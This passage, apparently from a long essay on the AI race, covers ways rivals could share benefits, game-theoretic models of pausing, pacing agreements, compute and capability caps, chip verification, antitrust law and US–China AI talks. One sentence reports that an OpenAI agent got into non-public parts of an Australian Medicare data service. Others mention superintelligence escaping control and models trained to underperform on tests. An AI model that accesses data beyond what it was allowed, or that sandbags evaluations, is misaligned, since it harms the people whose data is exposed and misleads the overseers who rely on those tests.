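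| 10% | 0.67 | 25% | 0.89 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 33% |
| One third | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Promising the loser a share would help less if each team knew its own strength, because weak teams would still gamble. But even a modest share could reduce the danger a good deal.

Rapid growth would make an even split more attractive. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to imagine humanity with a thousand times its present resources. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if it would leave almost everyone better off and almost nobody worse off. The word comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that help some people and harm no one.

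A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, assumes that people value each doubling of their resources equally. Suppose two sides start with half each. One side can accept half of a larger total or try to grab 90 per cent, at the risk of a conflict that leaves it no richer than before. If the total grows by half, the grab is worth trying only if the chance of conflict is below 59 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, an 8 per cent chance of conflict is enough to make the grab not worth trying.

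The argument is good for wealth. Drexler concedes that growth does less for people who care about status, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem. He also says that unequal parties can be secure against each other, but defers the detailed case. A government that fears its rival's army will want that case before it accepts a smaller share.

### Trading over different goals

Groups that want different things can do better than splitting everything equally. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about the world's poor. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better as a result.

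Direct opponents can trade too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. Their gifts would cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The rival AI donors who fought over Alex Bores's candidacy could have done something similar with equal amounts of their money. In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to match Republican and Democratic donors in this way. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of doubts about its legality, which the Federal Election Commission left unresolved after a 3–3 vote.

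MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to whole galaxies. They imagine that most people want a familiar sort of good life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. If each group placed 90 per cent of the value on its preferred part, each would get 90 per cent of what it wanted, compared with 50 per cent if they divided every part equally. This works even for groups that always want more. MacAskill once thought the future would probably achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. Partly because of such arguments, he now estimates 5 to 10 per cent, though both figures are only his judgement.

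Trade does little to help groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two governments that both want to lead the world in AI are in a similar position. They may still be able to trade over issues outside AI, as the naval powers did in Washington in 1922, when they settled disputes over alliances and island bases as well as battleships.

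Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. If Paul promises Victoria that he will give up meat, she has to believe that he is keeping his promise and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Receipts and deposits can help show that he is keeping it, but nobody can check what would have happened without the deal. A laboratory could likewise ask for payment to abandon an AI model that it never meant to build.

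### Pledges, shares and joint projects

Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone whom superintelligence puts at risk deserves part of the benefit, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. Economic growth could make it cheap to pay everyone. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output would give each person $40,000 a year.

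The simplest way to share the future is a profit-sharing pledge. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", in which an AI firm promises to give away much of any profit above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is over $1 trillion a year, so the firm pays nothing unless its profits are enormous.

OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned the rest to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares instead. The nonprofit may get more under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it would get far less if the company came to dominate the economy, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

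Joint ownership would give outsiders a legal claim instead of a promise. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that AGI companies should welcome shareholders from around the world, under safety rules set by the host government. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American laboratory would stand to lose money if China attacked the laboratory. Bostrom says the present system is already an imperfect version of this model, which he proposes without great conviction. Foreign shareholders would depend on the host government to respect their property, and China may doubt that it would, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Joint ownership also would not help people too poor to buy shares, and small shareholders would have no say in how the AI behaves.

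A merged international project would share control as well as income. In a series of essays on such projects, published in January 2026, Forethought proposed Intelsat as one model. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members had votes in proportion to the money they put in. A similar AGI project could give a board seat to every country that supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment. But the United States at first held a majority in Intelsat, and the Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own network. China would probably refuse to join an AGI project on those terms, and the United States would be reluctant to offer better ones while it is ahead.

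A joint project would also be hard to run. A software developer who commented on *Superintelligence 28* expected an international team to be slow and produce poor code. He suggested that one core team do the work while outside teams check it for flaws. This would also let distrustful countries see what the core team was building, but it would make spying easier. Bostrom thought such a project might have to be almost completely isolated from the world.

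### Living under different rules

People who share money can still disagree about how to live. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on values. Its title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. For AI, the paper's view suggests helping communities with different rules live side by side instead of looking for one set of values that all of humanity shares. For example, communities that share DAIR's outlook could refuse systems that Andreessen's followers embrace.

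Such communities would still need some common rules, for example on whether people may leave and which weapons a community may build. Yudkowsky rejected starting with a superintelligence that simply grants each person's own wishes, because its programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. He thought that a collective decision could later hand power to individuals, but that if individuals were guaranteed this power from the start, they could never undo a mistake in the original rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, warn that a majority might ban things it has little use for but a minority values highly.

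### Goals that exclude each other

Some people object to certain practices no matter where they happen. Someone who believes that AIs can suffer might not tolerate a country that ran millions of suffering AIs, however far away. Suppose that each square-root group in the division example loses an amount h if the other's way of life survives anywhere, and that the winner of a fight would eliminate the loser's way of life. Splitting is then worth 0.71 − h, while fighting is worth 0.50 − 0.50h. Fighting is better when h is above 0.41, and a 10 per cent risk of ruin raises that threshold only to 0.47.

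Groups with different goals could agree to ban a few practices everywhere and leave everything else to each community. Often one side cares a great deal about a practice and the other hardly at all, so the first could get a ban by conceding little in return. But each new ban takes away some of the freedom that made sharing the future attractive, so the list has to be short.

The dispute over whether to build superintelligence is harder, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten people everywhere. Two methods that Ord suggests for choosing between projects would not settle it. He considers two people who could each work alone on their own project but would achieve more by working together on one of them. They could flip a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project they choose could compensate the other. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone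 would refuse both, because the coin flip would leave a 50 per cent chance of extinction and compensation would be worthless if everyone died.

Some people who want to stop superintelligence today do not oppose it permanently. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal described a superintelligence that he hoped to see built if somebody could make it safe. People who think this way might accept a deal on when to build it and what evidence to require first. De Garis's Terrans, who want no artilects at all, would gain only time from such a deal.

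### Threats and broken promises

A group known to compromise may attract threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Even if people used only a small part of the world's resources to carry out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

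Payments can also encourage people to become dangerous. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The deal broke down in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea had other reasons to want a bomb, but other governments could see that a weapons programme was useful in negotiations.

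One reply is to refuse to pay anyone who creates a danger only to be paid for removing it. That is sensible but difficult, because a threat can look just like a sincere plan. In 2018 Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested giving an AI an extra goal that matters to nobody else, so that extortionists would threaten that goal instead of the AI's real goals. This would work only if the AI cared about the extra goal just as much. Giving every person the same share, as compensation for risk, seems more practical, because nobody could get more by becoming more dangerous.

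The commitment problem applies here too, because a winner that no one can punish may keep everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. But the losers need such a contract before the race ends, and afterwards the winner would control the system that enforces it. Bostrom and colleagues offer a better reason for hope. An extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its income, so it would need only a little goodwill to share. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, and think it matters most that the amount is not zero.

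Even if the winner of an AI race could easily spare the losers a share of the future, it may refuse if it dislikes what they would do with it. In 1598 Henry IV of France ended decades of religious war with the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in certain places and keep garrisons in dozens of towns. The crown took those towns in the 1620s but left the right to worship. In 1685 Louis XIV abolished that right too, and about 200,000 Protestants fled the country. Tolerating them had done him little harm, but he wanted a Catholic France. Groups that expect to lose an AI race would be safer with protections they control themselves, such as a veto in a joint project or computers on their own soil, and they would have to get these while the leader still needed their agreement.

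## How rival AI projects could agree to slow down

The likely losers of an AI race need time to win protections from the leader, and everybody needs time to learn how to control the AI that comes out of it. A pacing agreement between rival projects would provide some of that time. No such agreement exists yet. It would need six things:

1. A quantity to limit. The parties could cap the computing power that goes into training a model, the number of chips each side owns, or how much better a new model may be than the last one.
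2. A way to measure that quantity which all the parties accept.
3. Verification, because each party will suspect the others of going faster than they admit.
4. A response to cheating that takes away what the cheat gained and that the others would really carry out.
5. Legal permission, since competition law forbids most agreements between firms to hold back a product.
6. A reason for each party to stay. A party without one will look for ways round the rest.

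### When a state would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines the common argument that a moratorium on superintelligence cannot work because each state would do better to carry on, whatever the other did. It models two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state can end up with a safe win (worth 1), a safe loss (worth 1 − W) or a catastrophe (worth −C to both states). W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). It partly reflects hostility between the states, as enmity does in the race models. C can be any size, whereas in the 2013 race model a disaster was no worse than a bitter enemy's success.

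A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure). One state can then expect these payoffs:

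| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, though both states would gain if both paused. When C is 3, each state does best to match its rival, so it will pause only if it trusts the rival to pause too. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The best strategy changes at C = 1.5 and C = 7.5. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.5, these thresholds drop to 0.25 and 3.25, so making defeat more tolerable makes a pause easier to reach.

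Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They add a fourth, Subversion, in which one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A pause becomes more attractive when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible, since racing might then gain nothing.

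Inspections would help most in Trust, where states race only because they suspect each other. In Preemption, someone would first have to change what the states stand to gain or lose.

The result depends heavily on how leaders see the danger. In the simplified version, a leader who thinks racing carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, rather than 15 per cent, will race against a pausing rival unless a catastrophe would be about 37 times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But presidents will make the decision, and Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.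 Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium in everybody's interest could still fail because nobody could verify it.

### Paying a laggard in technology

A laggard that is tempted to race needs something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests that the leader could offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. In the paper's model, two states do research over many periods, and their knowledge accumulates at a rate that depends partly on luck. Small advances bring immediate benefits, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states when either first deploys them. The state that reaches a distant milestone first gains a great deal, and the other loses.

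Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing technology with it. Suppose the leader offers the laggard more each year than it gains by racing close behind. After a year or two without research, the laggard would be too far behind to threaten anyone, so the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresees this would refuse the offer. If the leader pays everything in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

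Whether the states can make this bargain depends on the gap between them. If small advances are worth little, a leader can persuade a distant laggard not to compete. If small advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the bargain requires a moderate gap. A laggard that is far behind can't force the leader to share, and one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop competing. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even if the states cannot fully observe each other, which is encouraging for AI.

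One historical precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though alliances are part of the reason. Such help can backfire. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

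Such a deal could backfire more easily with AI, because a model that is good at harmless research may also be good at designing its successor. Stafford and Trager expect leaders to have trouble hiding discoveries, since they usually have to sell products to profit from what they discover. But AI firms now use their own models to speed up research, so they can gain from a model they never release. The leader must also have something the laggard wants. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington would probably be afraid to offer anything more tempting.

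### What to limit

Many proposals would cap the number of operations a developer may use to train one model, because computing power is the easiest quantity to count. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence in December that such a cap might not work as intended. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more to AI's recent gains in ability than extra computing has. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

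Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a developer who kept to a cap of 10²⁶ operations could, two years from now, train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. To keep models from becoming more capable, the cap would have to fall to a sixth of its level every year. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that it would be better to limit all the computing a firm uses for research. That would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms, as well as the final training run.

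The parties could instead limit how capable AI models are, as measured by tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and an agreement might allow a rise of only seven. This would limit what people fear more directly, but a test score is easier to manipulate than a count of chips. A developer could train a model to do badly on the agreed tests, or withhold its best model and submit a weaker one. A workable agreement would probably need both kinds of limit, with surprising test results prompting a closer look at how a firm had used its chips.

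### Checking on a rival

Only a few companies make advanced chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide, so states could monitor computing more easily than most other aspects of AI. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The chips' owner would have to describe a permitted training run that produced each snapshot, and inspectors would repeat small parts of that run to check the description.

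Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If they picked 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, and a forbidden run had used 1,000 of the declared chips, the chance of missing all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. If the run had used only 100, the chance of missing them all would be 37 per cent. The method works best against large runs, and it would not cover chips that a country has not declared.

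How good the inspections must be depends on how much a party could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. If an agreement halves the pace of progress, a party that secretly continues at full speed gains half a month of progress for every month it escapes detection. Quarterly inspections would limit the gain to about six weeks. A six-week gain would matter little today, but could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself within weeks.

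If one party cheated, the others could speed up again. This would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid, so a party considering cheating might doubt that they would do it. Governments could make more believable threats, such as cutting off a firm's supply of chips or barring its models from their markets.

### What the firms have said and done

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition from July, lists 1,171 signatories. It asks for government help with the tools needed for a slowdown, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down, because no company or country would do so alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, but none of the 20 people at the top of the list works for a Chinese firm. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

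On 12 September, within nine hours of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the leaders of three competing laboratories endorsed it. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) left open whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This was a concession, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay the sale. The voluntary accord that six firms signed with Trump the same month set no limit on the speed of AI development.

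The firms' releases since then show no sign of a slowdown. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch's index from 169 to 174, about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score by 17 November. The firms probably began work on these models before September, and the employees had asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt. But a firm could have shown restraint by holding a model back, and none of the three has announced that it did.

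Firms have done more to give outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

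METR has already used its access to measure the pace of development. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outside body can therefore check how fast a firm's AI is improving and publicly dispute the firm's account.

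Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean competitors have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the basis for it. An agreement between firms would need evaluators whom all of them trusted with their secrets. It would also need staff who felt free to talk to those evaluators, and OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak may have discouraged staff from doing so.

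### Permission to slow down

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, as a cartel does. Four consumers have sued leading AI firms, alleging such an agreement. They will have trouble proving it from public statements, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not show on its own that they conspired. They will also have trouble showing what they lost, since the firms have kept releasing better models.

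A real pact would be easier to challenge in court, even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence and held that only Congress could exempt an industry for such a reason. Courts do protect competitors who jointly ask the government for rules, so the employees' request to Washington was legally safer than a private deal between their employers would have been.

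The government can also let rivals coordinate and protect them from antitrust claims. It did this for medical suppliers during the pandemic in 2020, using the Defense Production Act. A pacing agreement under public supervision could work similarly and leave firms free to compete on price and quality. That would partly answer the complaint about cartels, although customers would still wait longer for better models.

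A law that required firms to slow down would remove the problem, because a firm that obeys a law is not conspiring. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

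- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

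Approval before release would affect what the public can use, but a firm could keep improving a model it used only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with such internal work, but it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. None of these laws would bind a Chinese company working in China.

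### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted, but each government then published its own list of what the two had settled. The White House's wording comes from its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, and China's from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

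| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Neither government mentioned slowing down. Their texts are similar but use different terms for their subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list does not use the new term. This difference is harmless in a dialogue, but it would matter in an agreement that limited "super intelligence", because the parties would have to know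 which systems the term covered.

They also stressed different points afterwards. China's foreign minister said that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful preparation for an agreement to slow down, since governments that test models in the same way could later agree on a limit.

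It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government appears to have reported a separate session or any decision from one.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ too. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry reported that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control but described no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders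 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't say what the minimum guardrails are. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It may be broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but nobody can verify compliance with either one.

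The incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake if an AI from one country attacked computers in the other. However, the two governments have not said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that unless they agree on these points, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

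A hotline between governments would also depend on firms reporting incidents promptly, because a government can't warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare data service, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

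So far, the two countries have promised to talk about AI and to warn each other, and their presidents have talked. Neither has agreed to limit development or to let the other inspect anything. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust may prevent even that.

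### The case against pacing

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules to keep competitors out. Nearly three months later, neither firm has visibly slowed. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, which gives it a strong reason to keep growing. A leading firm would gain if everybody stopped where they were, and a firm further back, such as Musk's, would gain if the leaders waited for it to catch up.

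Sacks's test is only partly fair. The employees and executives had said that they wanted to slow down together because doing it alone would achieve little, and Gan's model supports that claim. But each firm could go beyond general support by stating how much it would slow down if named rivals did the same, and by letting embedded evaluators confirm that it did. A firm would lose little by making this promise if the others refused. The firms would need the government's approval, though, because lawyers might treat even a public offer as an invitation to collude.

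Projects outside an agreement could also gain from it. They could hire impatient researchers, win customers and perhaps catch up. Kaplan's figures show that a well-run laboratory needs less computing than outsiders believed, which weakens the usual reply that few organisations can afford frontier AI and that governments can control the chips. An agreement among four American firms might gain several months, but a longer one would have to include the projects closest behind them.

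The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, says that a moratorium by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

How much delay the American lead allows depends on how China responds. Suppose the American firms are six months ahead and cut their pace by half. If Chinese firms continue at full speed, they catch up after 12 months, and the frontier is then six months behind where it would have been. If Chinese firms slow to three-quarters of their old speed because they have less to copy, they take 24 months to catch up and the delay is a year. In both cases, the American firms then have no lead left to use for further delay.

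Amodei would use chip controls to lengthen the US lead. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that falls too far behind can no longer make the leader share anything, and the race continues when the rewards are high. The controls would help bring about an agreement only if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for limits it could verify.
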